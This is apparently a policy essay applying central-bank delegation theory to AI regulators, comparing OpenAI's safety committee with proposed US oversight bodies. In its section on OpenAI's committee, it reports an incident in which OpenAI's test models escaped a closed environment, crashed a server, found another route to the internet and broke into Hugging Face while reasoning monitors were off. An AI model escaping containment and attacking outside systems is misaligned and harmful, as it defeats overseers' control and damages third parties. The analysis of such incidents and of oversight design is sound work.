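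Anthropic still says it will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over all its competitors, or if all of them can make a strong case that their own models are safe. In April 2026 it clarified that it also remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. The two conditions suggest that competition is a large part of the problem. A delegate with power over a single company could stop it from breaking its commitments but could not stop its rivals. Anthropic writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers and judge their safety arguments.

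The episode is therefore good evidence that a company in a race cannot count on keeping its promises. It is weaker evidence for appointing a biased regulator, because Rogoff's argument is about what a government would do, and governments can bind every company within their borders. Whether a government's regulator would be tempted to abandon a strict policy is a separate question.

### How an unbiased regulator can encourage risk

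The numbers in this example are illustrative. Releasing an AI model is worth 8 to society, and the lab that develops it earns 5 of that. The lab ignores harm to other people. If it spends 2 on safety while building the model, the expected harm falls from 6 to 1.

| | Lab skips the safety work | Lab does the safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the release to society | 8 | 8 |
| Expected harm | 6 | 1 |
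| Cost of the safety work | 0 | 2 |
| Society's net gain | 2 | 5 |
| Lab's profit | 5 | 3 |

The lab earns more by skipping safety work that society wants it to do. Lawfare's *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* describes how a company that invests more in safety releases its models later, loses customers, and may lose the investors who pay for its next model.

A regulator sees the finished model and decides whether to allow it. Once it is built, even the unsafe model is worth 2 to society, so a regulator who shares the public's aims will approve it. The lab foresees this and skips the safety work, and society ends up with 2. The regulator could threaten to block unsafe models but would not want to carry out the threat, just as the government in Kydland and Prescott's example would not want to leave finished houses unprotected from floods.

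Now suppose the regulator multiplies every harm by a weight w. This regulator blocks the unsafe model if 6w is more than 8, and allows the safer one if w is less than 8. If w is between 1.33 and 8, the lab does the safety work, because otherwise it could not sell the model. Society nets 5, and the regulator never has to block anything. If w is above 8, the regulator would block both versions, so the lab releases nothing and society gets 0, which is worse than with an unbiased regulator.

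Rogoff's model has a single best weight, but here a wide range of weights works equally well because the regulator only says yes or no. The choice of weight matters more if AI models differ in value, because a more valuable model makes it more tempting to approve an unsafe version, and the regulator then needs a larger bias. For example, when a release is worth 12 instead of 8, the regulator needs a weight above 2 to make the lab do the safety work.

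Some models may be impossible to make safe at a reasonable cost. If the expected harm is 6 whatever the lab does, releasing the model is still worth 2 to society, but the biased regulator blocks it. These models correspond to Rogoff's shocks, and the lost value to the stabilisation cost. If a share q of models is like this, society's average gain is 5(1 − q) with the biased regulator and 2 with an unbiased one. Society therefore gains more from the biased regulator only if q is below 60%. With the biased regulator, the average gain is 3.5 when q is 30%, but only 1 when q is 80%.

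An override could limit this loss, as it does for a central bank. Suppose an unusually valuable model is worth 20, its expected harm is 6, and nobody can make it safer. A regulator that puts a weight of 6 on harm would block it, although releasing it would gain society 14. If the government lost 3 by overruling the regulator, it would still overrule this decision, but not ordinary ones, where it would gain only 2. If it lost less than 2, it would also allow unsafe models that the lab could have made safer, and the lab would stop making them safer.

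The example assumes the lab cannot add the safety work later. If it can, an unbiased regulator may be enough. Suppose fixing a finished model costs the usual 2 plus an extra amount d for delay and rebuilding. Society nets 5 − d if the regulator insists on the fix and 2 if it approves the model as it is, so even an unbiased regulator will insist if d is below 3. A lab that expects this will do the work early to avoid the extra cost.

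The case for bias is therefore strongest for safeguards that developers have to build in from the start. Anthropic protects its models against misuse partly with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers, which a company can add to a finished model. But for the most capable systems, Anthropic also recommends a strong argument that nobody has trained them, deliberately or by accident, to have dangerous goals. If a developer discovers such goals only after training, correcting them could be much more expensive.

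Competition from labs the regulator doesn't control also weakens the result. The lab's profit after the safety work is 3, so it will abandon the model if being late to market costs it more than 3 in sales lost to foreign rivals. A foreign lab may then release an unsafe model, which could harm the country that blocked its own. A safety-leaning regulator needs authority over most of the serious competitors, or at least over what they sell in a market too large for them to give up.

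### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Rogoff has argued for caution about AI on different grounds. His August 2026 column, *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine*, responds to an incident in which AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Rogoff accepts that regulators will make mistakes and that some rules will be too strict, but he argues that governments can correct those mistakes, whereas the consequences of rushing may be permanent. The column does not mention his model of central banking.

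The asymmetry is a good reason to be careful, but an unbiased regulator would take it into account too. Suppose the expected harm of 6 comes from a 1% chance of a disaster that would do 600 in harm. Extra testing would reduce the benefit to society by 1 and would have an even chance of finding the flaw that leads to the disaster, if there is one. Releasing the model at once yields 2. Testing first yields about 4, because it halves the expected harm to 3. A regulator who shares the public's aims will therefore order the tests. A bias is useful only if something, such as pressure from the lab or a coming election, would stop that regulator from ordering them.

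Strict rules also do permanent harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a drug that the regulator later approves. Rogoff himself expects AI to speed up research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease, so delaying AI could do the same kind of harm.

The best evidence on the harm caution can do comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs. It can make two errors, approving a drug that does not work or rejecting one that does. A stricter statistical threshold makes the first error less likely and, for a trial of a given size, the second more likely. The conventional threshold allows a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) notes that this kind of threshold came to medicine from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product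 by mistake does much less harm.

In the published version of that study, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) used data on each disease's burden to calculate the threshold that would minimize expected harm to patients. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few treatments, it was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times as lenient as the standard. For prostate cancer it was 1.2% to 1.5%, stricter than the standard. The earlier version gave 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. By this measure, a single threshold makes the FDA too cautious about some diseases and not cautious enough about others. A safety-leaning body that treated every AI model with the same suspicion could make both mistakes.

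These calculations take the mix of good and bad drugs as given, but a lenient standard can change what companies submit. A company with a worthless drug will pay for a trial if the revenue from approval, multiplied by the chance of passing by luck, exceeds the trial's cost. If the trial costs $50 million and approval would bring in $1 billion, the trial is profitable at any threshold above 5%. At a threshold of 25%, the expected revenue from a worthless drug would be $250 million. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) builds on this reasoning and recommends a threshold of roughly a quarter of the ratio of cost to revenue, or 1.25% here. As in the release example, a regulator who considers only the product under review will be too lenient, because a stricter standard also improves the mix of drugs that companies submit.

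Governments can be slow to correct strict rules. Since 1997, American law has allowed the FDA to approve a drug based on one good trial with supporting evidence, but the agency made this its default only in February 2026 (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). Even then, former senior officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the change (Al-Faruque, 2026). The agency's 2026 draft guidance also lets it agree with a company, in specific contexts, on some trial designs that do not follow the usual limit on false positives (*Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, 2026).

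Given this evidence, Rogoff's asymmetry holds only for the largest risks. A society can recover from a delay to useful products, even though some of its members cannot, but it might not recover from the worst disasters people fear from AI. Most decisions about AI don't involve risks that large. A principal who appoints a cautious delegate because some harms are irreversible should therefore limit the delegate's extra caution to models that could plausibly cause such a disaster.

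### Judging a regulator when nothing happens

Inflation figures come out every month, so a principal can find out within a few years whether a central banker is doing the job. A body that exists to prevent catastrophes will usually have none on its record, whether it is good or bad. Suppose good regulation reduces the annual chance of a disaster from 5% to 1%. The chance of seven years without a disaster is then 93% with good regulation and 70% without it. Even twenty years without a disaster are only about 2.3 times as likely under the good regulator as under the bad one.

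Many central banks already face this problem because they are responsible for financial stability, including preventing banking crises, as well as prices. In an April 2026 speech, *Central bank independence – in need of further thinking*, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey called delegation in this area "a less robust contract" than in monetary policy. No single number can serve as the target, and success comes "when nothing happens". The line between acceptable risk and danger is also hard to draw.

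Bailey sees a temptation in financial regulation similar to the one behind the inflation bias, since governments want a stable financial system but may lower standards to increase lending and growth. Private interests are also more directly involved than in monetary policy, because a rule about a bank's capital affects particular firms, which lobby against it, while an interest rate affects everybody. Bailey finds that the challenge to independence is strongest when an authority regulates individual firms, and that lobbying grows as the last crisis recedes. A body that approved individual AI models would face both problems, perhaps for many years before any disaster reminded people why it existed.

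Such pressure can cancel a moderate bias. In the release example, a regulator with a weight of 1.5 is strict enough to make the lab do the safety work. If lobbying gives an unbiased government half the say over each decision, the effective weight falls to 1.25 and the lab goes back to skipping it. The regulator would then need a weight above 1.67 to make the lab do the work.

A count of crises leaves out the ones that supervisors prevented. Researchers have used non-performing loans, which borrowers are failing to repay, as a partial substitute. Every bank has some, and supervisors try to reduce them directly. *Does regulatory and supervisory independence affect financial stability?* (Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth, 2020) studied more than 3,000 banks in 43 countries and found fewer bad loans after reforms that made bank supervisors more independent of politicians.

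In 2025, Fraccaroli and colleagues published a later version that extended the work to 98 countries between 1999 and 2019. Sowerbutts (2025), in *Regulatory independence and financial stability*, reports that each one-unit rise in their index of supervisory independence was associated with a 0.4 percentage point lower share of bad loans. The usual index of central bank independence showed no such relationship, so independence in one task does not guarantee results in another. Independence also seemed to limit the rise in bad loans during crises, but this finding was less robust. A principal most wants to know whether independence makes crises less frequent, but crises were too rare for the researchers to test this.

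The 2020 version also found that banks lent less after these reforms, although they were no less efficient or profitable. Some of the loans they didn't make would probably have gone bad, but others might have paid for useful investment, and the figures don't show how many were of each kind. If a safety-leaning body reduced the number of AI models on the market, it would be similarly unclear how many of the missing models would have been harmful and how many useful. Two of the three researchers worked at the Bank of England, which supervises banks and benefits from the case for independence.

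A safety-leaning body could use similar substitutes, such as how often outside testers defeat a model's safeguards or how quickly companies report accidents. But these may be weaker evidence about catastrophes than bad loans are about banking crises. Anthropic's recent models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results don't show that it is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models become available before such trials finish.

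Better measurement would reduce the need for a biased delegate, because the government could charge labs for the harm they risk, much as Walsh would charge a central banker for inflation. In the release example, a charge of half the expected harm leaves the lab with 2.5 if it does the safety work and 2 if it does not. The lab therefore does the safety work when it can, and still releases worthwhile models that nobody can make safer.

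The government could instead make the lab pay after a disaster, which avoids having to estimate the probability. But if the harm comes from a 1% chance of a disaster costing 600, this works only if the lab can pay at least 240. A lab that would go bankrupt after paying 100 has an expected loss of only 1, so it still skips the work. Penalties therefore work least well for the largest risks, where the case for caution is strongest.

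The regulator's job can also create a bias. If a model causes a disaster, people will know who approved it, but few will hear of the benefits a blocked model would have had. An official who wants to protect their reputation will therefore lean towards caution, whatever their personal views. Suppose this concern triples the weight an official puts on harm, and the principal also appoints someone who personally gives harm three times the public's weight. If the two effects multiply, the official gives harm nine times the public's weight, and nothing gets released in the example. A principal should work out how cautious the job will make an ordinary person before looking for an unusually cautious one.

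### Caring more about harm, or expecting more of it

Rogoff's central banker has a weight bias but sees the economy as the public does. People who want stricter control of AI may instead have a belief bias, because many of them think a catastrophe is more likely than other people do. It is hard to tell which bias someone has from their decisions alone. The unsafe model, for example, has a 1% chance of a disaster with a harm of 600. A regulator who gives harm double weight counts the expected harm as 12, as does one who gives it normal weight but thinks the chance is 2%, so both block the release.

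More generally, a regulator who multiplies the odds of a disaster by r believes its probability to be

p′ = rp/(1 − p + rp)

where p is the probability that the public would accept. When p is small, p′ is close to rp, so the regulator makes nearly the same decisions as one who multiplies the harm by r. With p = 1% and r = 5, p′ is 4.8%. When disasters are likely the equivalence fails, because a probability cannot exceed one. With p = 30%, multiplying the odds by 5 gives 68%, which has the same effect as a weight of only 2.3.

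The difference matters to anyone who relies on the regulator's forecasts. An official with a weight bias can honestly report a 1% chance of disaster and still block the model. Insurers and other government departments can then use the 1% in their own decisions. If the official mistakenly believes the chance is 5%, anyone who trusts the forecast will make the same error.

Evidence also affects the two biases differently. If the regulator is too pessimistic about something that happens often, such as how many models fail a standard test, experience should gradually correct the mistake. But the regulator's extra caution will then disappear, and with it the lab's reason to do the safety work. A weight bias can last because it does not depend on the facts. A mistaken belief about unprecedented catastrophes could last just as long, because there is little experience to correct it.

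A principal can check beliefs by scoring them. The usual method asks for a probability p, waits to see whether the event happens, and charges the forecaster (1 − p)² if it does and p² if it does not. If the forecaster thinks the true chance is q, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

This is smallest when p = q, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. No such test exists for a weight, because a weight expresses a value, not a prediction.

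Scoring someone's forecasts of rare events takes many forecasts. Over a hundred independent cases, forecasts of 1% and 5% differ by only four expected events, and nobody will observe a hundred comparable chances of an AI catastrophe. But ten forecasts are usually enough to expose an official who says 50% when the true chance is 10%. A principal should therefore ask for many forecasts about ordinary events, such as whether testers will break a safeguard within a month. Poor scores on these would be a reason to doubt the official's judgment about catastrophes, though good scores would not prove it sound.

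Published probabilities would also help a principal estimate the weight a regulator puts on harm. If a regulator expects a harm of 6 and blocks a release worth 8, its weight on harm must be at least 1.33. If it expects a harm of 1 and still blocks the release, the weight is at least 8, and the principal has probably appointed a zealot. Montazerhodjat and Lo propose a similar inference for the FDA, using its threshold to infer the relative importance it attaches to the two errors.

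This works only if the regulator states its real beliefs, which depends partly on who makes the decision. A government that shares the public's aims would block a release worth 8 if it thought the chance of the disaster was above 1.33%. A regulator that gives harm double weight would want to block it above 0.67%. If the regulator can only advise and the true chance is 1%, it is tempted to report 2% so that the government blocks the release. Giving the regulator the decision removes this reason to exaggerate, as in Dessein's comparison of advice with delegation, because it can report 1% and block the release anyway.

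Officials are again tempted to exaggerate the risk if their power depends on the probability they report. Suppose the law allows a regulator to block a model only if the chance of disaster exceeds 1.33%. An official who wants to block it at 1% then has to claim that the chance is above the threshold. An official who expects the government to override any decision based on a low probability has the same problem. The law should therefore let the delegate openly give harm more than its ordinary weight, instead of setting a threshold that makes exaggeration necessary.

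Anthropic's experience shows the same pressure in the opposite direction. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop work. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable judgements. He expects honesty to be easier now that a finding of high risk has less severe consequences. This change removes the distortion by weakening the link between evidence and action. A regulator with authority over the decision could keep that link and still report honestly, because it would have no incentive to exaggerate the risk, but it would depend on test results from labs that have a reason to understate it.

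### More cautious than whom?

Rogoff measures the delegate's bias against the aims of the public, which the government shares. In AI policy, the government and the public may want different things. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that discussions of safety had yet to gain much traction in the US federal government. Rogoff thinks both Washington and Beijing put speed ahead of safety. If the public cares more about safety than its government does, an official who shares the public's view will look biased to the ministers who appoint them.

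Correcting this difference does not remove the commitment problem. Suppose a government gives harm only 0.6 of the weight that the public does. A regulator with the public's weight of 1 would represent voters better, but would still approve the unsafe model in the release example, because its expected harm of 6 is less than its value of 8. The lab will do the safety work only if the regulator's weight is above 1.33, more than twice the government's. Raising the weight from 0.6 to 1 makes policy more representative, and any increase beyond 1 is the deliberate bias that needs Rogoff's justification.

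The difference also affects who should choose the delegate. A government that cares less about safety than the public does has no obvious reason to appoint someone who cares more. If it appoints someone lenient, strong legal protection would make that person hard to remove, as it would at a central bank. Confirmation by a second elected body would help only if its members were closer to the public's view than the government is.

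Opinion polls could show whether the public is more cautious than its government, but many questions do not separate caution from other reasons for wanting AI development to slow down. People may be worried about their jobs, distrust the companies, or think a disaster is likely, which is different from how much they care about avoiding one. A useful question would state the probabilities and what people would give up, for example by asking how long a delay to new medical treatments they would accept to reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. Asking officials the same question would show whether the two groups differ in their priorities or only in their expectations.

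The answer also depends on whom the poll covers. If half of the expected harm from a model would fall on people in other countries, a regulator who counts everybody equally will act like one who counts only domestic harm but gives it double weight. Voters at home may see this as a bias, even if people abroad would consider it fair. The same problem arises with people not yet born, who can't be polled. A legislature that wants the delegate to count these groups should say so in the mandate, since otherwise the delegate has to decide alone whose losses matter.

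Bailey warns that interest in financial stability surges after a crisis and fades in good times, when regulators should be building up defences. Opinion about AI could follow the same cycle, so a government might pick a delegate who is too strict just after an accident, or too lenient after several quiet years. It would do better to use answers collected over several years, and to decide how cautious the delegate should be before it has a particular model to approve.

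## Safety-leaning authorities over AI that exist or have been proposed

An authority over AI can be compared with a conservative central banker on five points: what it is mandated to value, who appoints and removes its members, who can override it, what it can block, and how anyone can check its performance. The closest existing match is a committee inside OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

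### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, benefits all of humanity. It later built a large business under the nonprofit's control and wanted to restructure so it could raise money more easily. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan because they supervise charities in those states. In October 2025 they let the business become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, in return for commitments.

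The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the main safety-leaning authorities over OpenAI. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit alone appoints those directors and can remove them. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the nonprofit's board, can require precautions, including halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

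The mission-only rule biases OpenAI's directors against profit more than towards safety. It makes them more cautious than an ordinary company board, but a director who weighs only the benefit to humanity has no bias relative to the public. Such a director would approve the unsafe model in the release example once it was finished, because it would still do more good than harm. The rule can still help, because the same directors oversee development and can insist on safety work while it is still easy to do. The committee's power to stop a release that passes the thresholds allows more caution than an unbiased director would show, but the published commitments include no criteria for when the committee should use it.

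The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. Its requests for more information had held up other models, and he recalled no resistance from the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by lawyers at two advocacy groups, quotes this testimony as encouraging but notes that outsiders do not know which models the committee delayed, or why. Two formal requests could mean that staff prepare models carefully because they expect scrutiny, or that the committee objects only when the company does not mind waiting.

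The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved models that OpenAI had not released, so a power to halt releases could not have prevented it. But the committee's authority also covers how OpenAI develops models, and there were several chances to intervene. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking ability but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the AI agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. The agents then found another way onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. The monitors that normally read the models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

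OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. If nobody had, the committee was like a central bank that has to ask the government for the inflation rate. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, had pointed to this weakness two years earlier. OpenAI's board relied on an internal safety group for its information, but the chief executive chose the group's members and they had no protection against removal. Caputo recommended giving them that protection, along with funding that did not depend on the company's growth.

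The September 2026 review found other gaps. The committee consists of part-time board members, and the reviewers found no public evidence that it had its own staff. Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board, so every other committee member would be on both sides of a dispute between the nonprofit and the company. OpenAI had until late October to name a second nonprofit-only director and had not done so when the review appeared. The nonprofit also holds a stake in the company worth close to $200 billion, which is meant to fund its charitable work. Its directors owe their duty to the mission, but a long delay to an important model could cost both the charity and the shareholders money.

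The reviewers rated OpenAI as compliant with the commitment on halting releases and as potentially in breach of three others, on the mission-only rule, resources for the nonprofit, and a majority of independent directors. The reviewers worked from public information and had called the restructuring a major loss for the public, so their ratings don't settle whether OpenAI complied.

They also criticised OpenAI's written policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI had promised to add safeguards for "critical" capabilities before any model reached that level. It then judged that a forthcoming model, Astra, might already have reached that level in hacking, while the safeguards were still unwritten. OpenAI slowed some training and announced new precautions in August. This is discretion in the sense used for monetary policy, because the company chose its precautions after it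 knew what it would have to give up for them. However, a detailed rule would have been hard to write earlier.

Formal authority may also not be enough in a crisis. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but within days he was back and the board was being replaced. The 2025 agreements add two state attorneys general who must receive notice of major changes in governance and could object publicly. Lohmann's theory suggests that an outside audience of this kind deters interference. However strong the committee becomes, it has authority over only one developer, and OpenAI faces the same pressure from rivals that led Anthropic to drop its pause commitment.

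### The proposals in Washington

By the summer of 2026 the US government was already restricting AI models one at a time. In June it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the demands excessive, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Companies facing unpredictable demands may prefer a regulator with published rules, and several have now asked for one.

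Their favourite model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private self-regulatory body that writes and enforces binding rules for US brokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). On 14 July Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI, with a board of independent technical experts and funding from the industry. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan.

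*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes how such a regulator would work. Developers would submit their models up to thirty days before release, for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but would later be required to offer a model in the United States. Thirty days may be enough to find a flaw in a finished model, but it is probably too short to correct one that arose in training. A regulator that sees models so late would be tempted to approve them, just as the unbiased regulator is in the release example.

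Days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for a FINRA-like regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing it. The report did not specify who would fund the regulator or what tests it would run. The administration also circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for AI developers, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

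In the Senate, the majority leader, John Thune, and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, worked on an AI bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The senators had not published the text, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises what Reuters learned of the draft. Developers of the most advanced models would have a legal duty to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

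Thune wanted a "light touch", which was still more than the president supported in public. Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026), in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*, quote a post in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Nine days later, Kight (2026) reported in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* that Thune thought Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails. But by the end of September the senators' talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November elections.

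*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wanted a pause until a new cabinet agency was in place. If Congress were slow to create a regulator, companies could keep releasing models under Thune's approach but would have to wait under Sanders's. Sanders's proposal would therefore give the industry a reason to want a working agency soon.

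Congress had passed none of these plans by early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills on advanced AI, not including Thune's or Sanders's. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before each release. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards.

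The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three. It is a discussion draft and the only one with support from both parties. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The regulator could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, which would address risks that arise long before a release. The power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

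The administration had a nonbinding accord with the leading companies. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration's task force adopted a charter in October. On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives January dates for control standards and reviews by company boards. An auditor can reveal that a company has broken its word, which gives the company more reason to keep it, but a company can still withdraw from a nonbinding accord.

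### Why designers want a private board

After the *Slaughter* ruling, a president could dismiss the head of a new federal AI regulator at any time and for any reason, because the Federal Reserve's exemption would not cover the regulator. The ruling removes the legal deterrent to dismissal and leaves only political ones, such as bad headlines or a hostile Senate.

A regulator without protection could still block models, and would do so under a president who wanted strict rules. It would not stay strict when a president changed course, perhaps because an election was close or a valuable model was ready for release. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, makes this objection to the Thune, Sanders and Treasury plans together, since each ends with an official whom the president can fire. (He describes the Treasury's FINRA-like body as reporting to a Treasury official, where Bloomberg named the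 SEC.)

Mark Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, concludes that a supervising agency's formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer it. He would expand the Commerce Department's existing centre for testing AI models into the supervisor and accept that the president will control it. Independence would come from a private nonprofit body below it, whose board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years and could be removed only by the board, not by the president.

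Membership would be compulsory for anyone with a model trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold that only a handful of models now pass. The members would elect some of the board, but governors with no material business ties to the industry would outnumber industry governors by two or three. FINRA's board is similarly balanced, with 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. On a board of 22, industry governors who vote together need only two of the others to win.

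A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a separate majority of the sitting independent ones. Thomas intends this to produce people whom both sides respect. The rule would also tend to keep out a deliberately biased delegate, because five of ten industry governors could block anyone they thought too cautious. The supervisor could also veto candidates. This procedure favours people to whom nobody strongly objects, whereas Rogoff's principal looks for someone who disagrees with the public in a particular direction.

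The body's staff would write rules, test models and audit developers from the selection of training data to monitoring after release. Models would have to pass safety tests even if a company used them only internally, so the body could act earlier than Hassabis's. A company that disputed a finding could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. A levy on companies that sell computing power would pay for good engineers, at around $1 million a year each. The law would set a minimum and a maximum for the levy so that a hostile government could not cut off the body's funding.

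Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would have no vote. Cloud companies could offer a foreign model only if the body had certified it. The supervisor would keep a register of approved versions of models that anyone can download. Thomas admits that determined individuals would get around these controls, but he expects the controls to cover most business use. The controls would therefore reduce the competitive pressure that weakens a committee inside a single company.

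The president would still have considerable influence over decisions. American constitutional law restricts how far Congress can hand public power to private bodies, so every rule would need the supervisor's approval. Thomas would make the supervisor give reasons, limit the subjects on which it can edit rules, and let courts settle disputes. These requirements would make an override slow and visible, broadly in line with Lohmann's theory. But they would protect old rules better than new ones. A president who could not repeal a testing standard might still have the supervisor reject its replacement, and AI changes so quickly that the old standard may soon be useless.

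The board's protection from removal is also uncertain. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down removal limits protecting the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress had set up as a private nonprofit. The Court distinguished that board from ordinary self-regulatory organisations because the government had created it and appointed its members. Thomas's board would mostly choose its own successors, which makes their protection easier to defend. Protection for its first independent governors would be harder to defend, since Congress would either name them in the law or set up a committee to select them.

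### The dispute over capture

Gadinis would give a private body the narrower job of writing a standard for how AI developers manage safety, and auditors would check whether each company followed it. He points to international accounting standards. The accounting profession set up a committee to write them in 1973, and it operated as a club for a quarter of a century. In 2001 it was reorganised as a board, with full-time members who gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has had a veto over who sits on the board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

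The same history shows how much a private body can depend on a public one. The accounting committee changed because the SEC would not recognise its rules otherwise. Thomas relies on a similar threat. The supervisor in his proposal could demand a rule by a fixed date and write its own if the private body failed to produce an adequate one. But a president who controls the supervisor and wants weak rules can keep it from making that threat, and the private body would then need its own reasons to be strict.

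Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, favours public oversight instead. Caputo, writing before *Slaughter*, also preferred democratic oversight to relying on companies' internal safeguards. One argument for public oversight comes from Tucker's test for delegation. A body that can block AI models decides how much risk millions of people must bear, and voters cannot remove a private board that decides badly. A private board is also protected from every president, including one elected to make AI safer. Hashim and colleagues mention a poll in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown in AI. If that is the public's view, a board whose members need the industry's consent could be further from public opinion than an agency the president controls.

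Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give a public regulator the same money, speed and expertise, but says it does not do so in practice because it will not let civil servants earn $1 million or exempt a single agency from the usual rulemaking procedures. This argument about what Congress will pass does not answer the objection about consent. A better answer would be for Congress to set the acceptable level of risk and let the private body choose the tests. The body would then have instrument independence but not goal independence, like the Bank of England.

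The most familiar danger is capture by the industry. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare AI companies paying their own evaluators to bond issuers paying the agencies that rated them, an arrangement that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They propose that only neutral funders pay for defining what counts as safe, while the industry pays for shared testing equipment. A majority of public governors is not a complete remedy, since critics of FINRA worry that its public governors acquire conflicts of interest over time.

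Thomas's levy on computing power spreads the cost more widely than a fee on developers, but Google both sells computing power and develops frontier models. Thomas also expects rivals to want each other's models examined, because any given rule burdens some of them more than others. That gives companies more reason to enforce existing rules than to agree on new ones that would slow all of them down. They may agree too readily on rules that keep out newcomers, so Thomas leaves the threshold for membership to the supervisor.

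Others worry more about excessive caution. After a Chinese company released a strong model, David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology, complained that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. A regulator could become too strict if people alarmed about AI came to dominate its staff. Few experts can test advanced models, and those who do not work for the developers may have entered the field because they expect a catastrophe. Officials who wanted the respect of other safety researchers for the sake of their careers would have another reason to be strict. Thomas's plan to license safety officers and give them a professional organization outside their companies could help them resist pressure from their employers, but people who earn their living from testing also have an interest in more tests.

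Capture by safety advocates would produce a biased delegate, as Rogoff recommended, but nobody would have chosen the size of the bias. The body would probably overestimate risks as well as give extra weight to safety, and scoring its forecasts would help to expose the overestimates. Industry capture is harder to detect this way, because a captured body could forecast accurately and still approve too much.

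### The designs compared

The table compares the Federal Reserve with the designs whose details are clearest.

| Authority | What it should value | Who appoints and removes | Who can override | What it can block | How others can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
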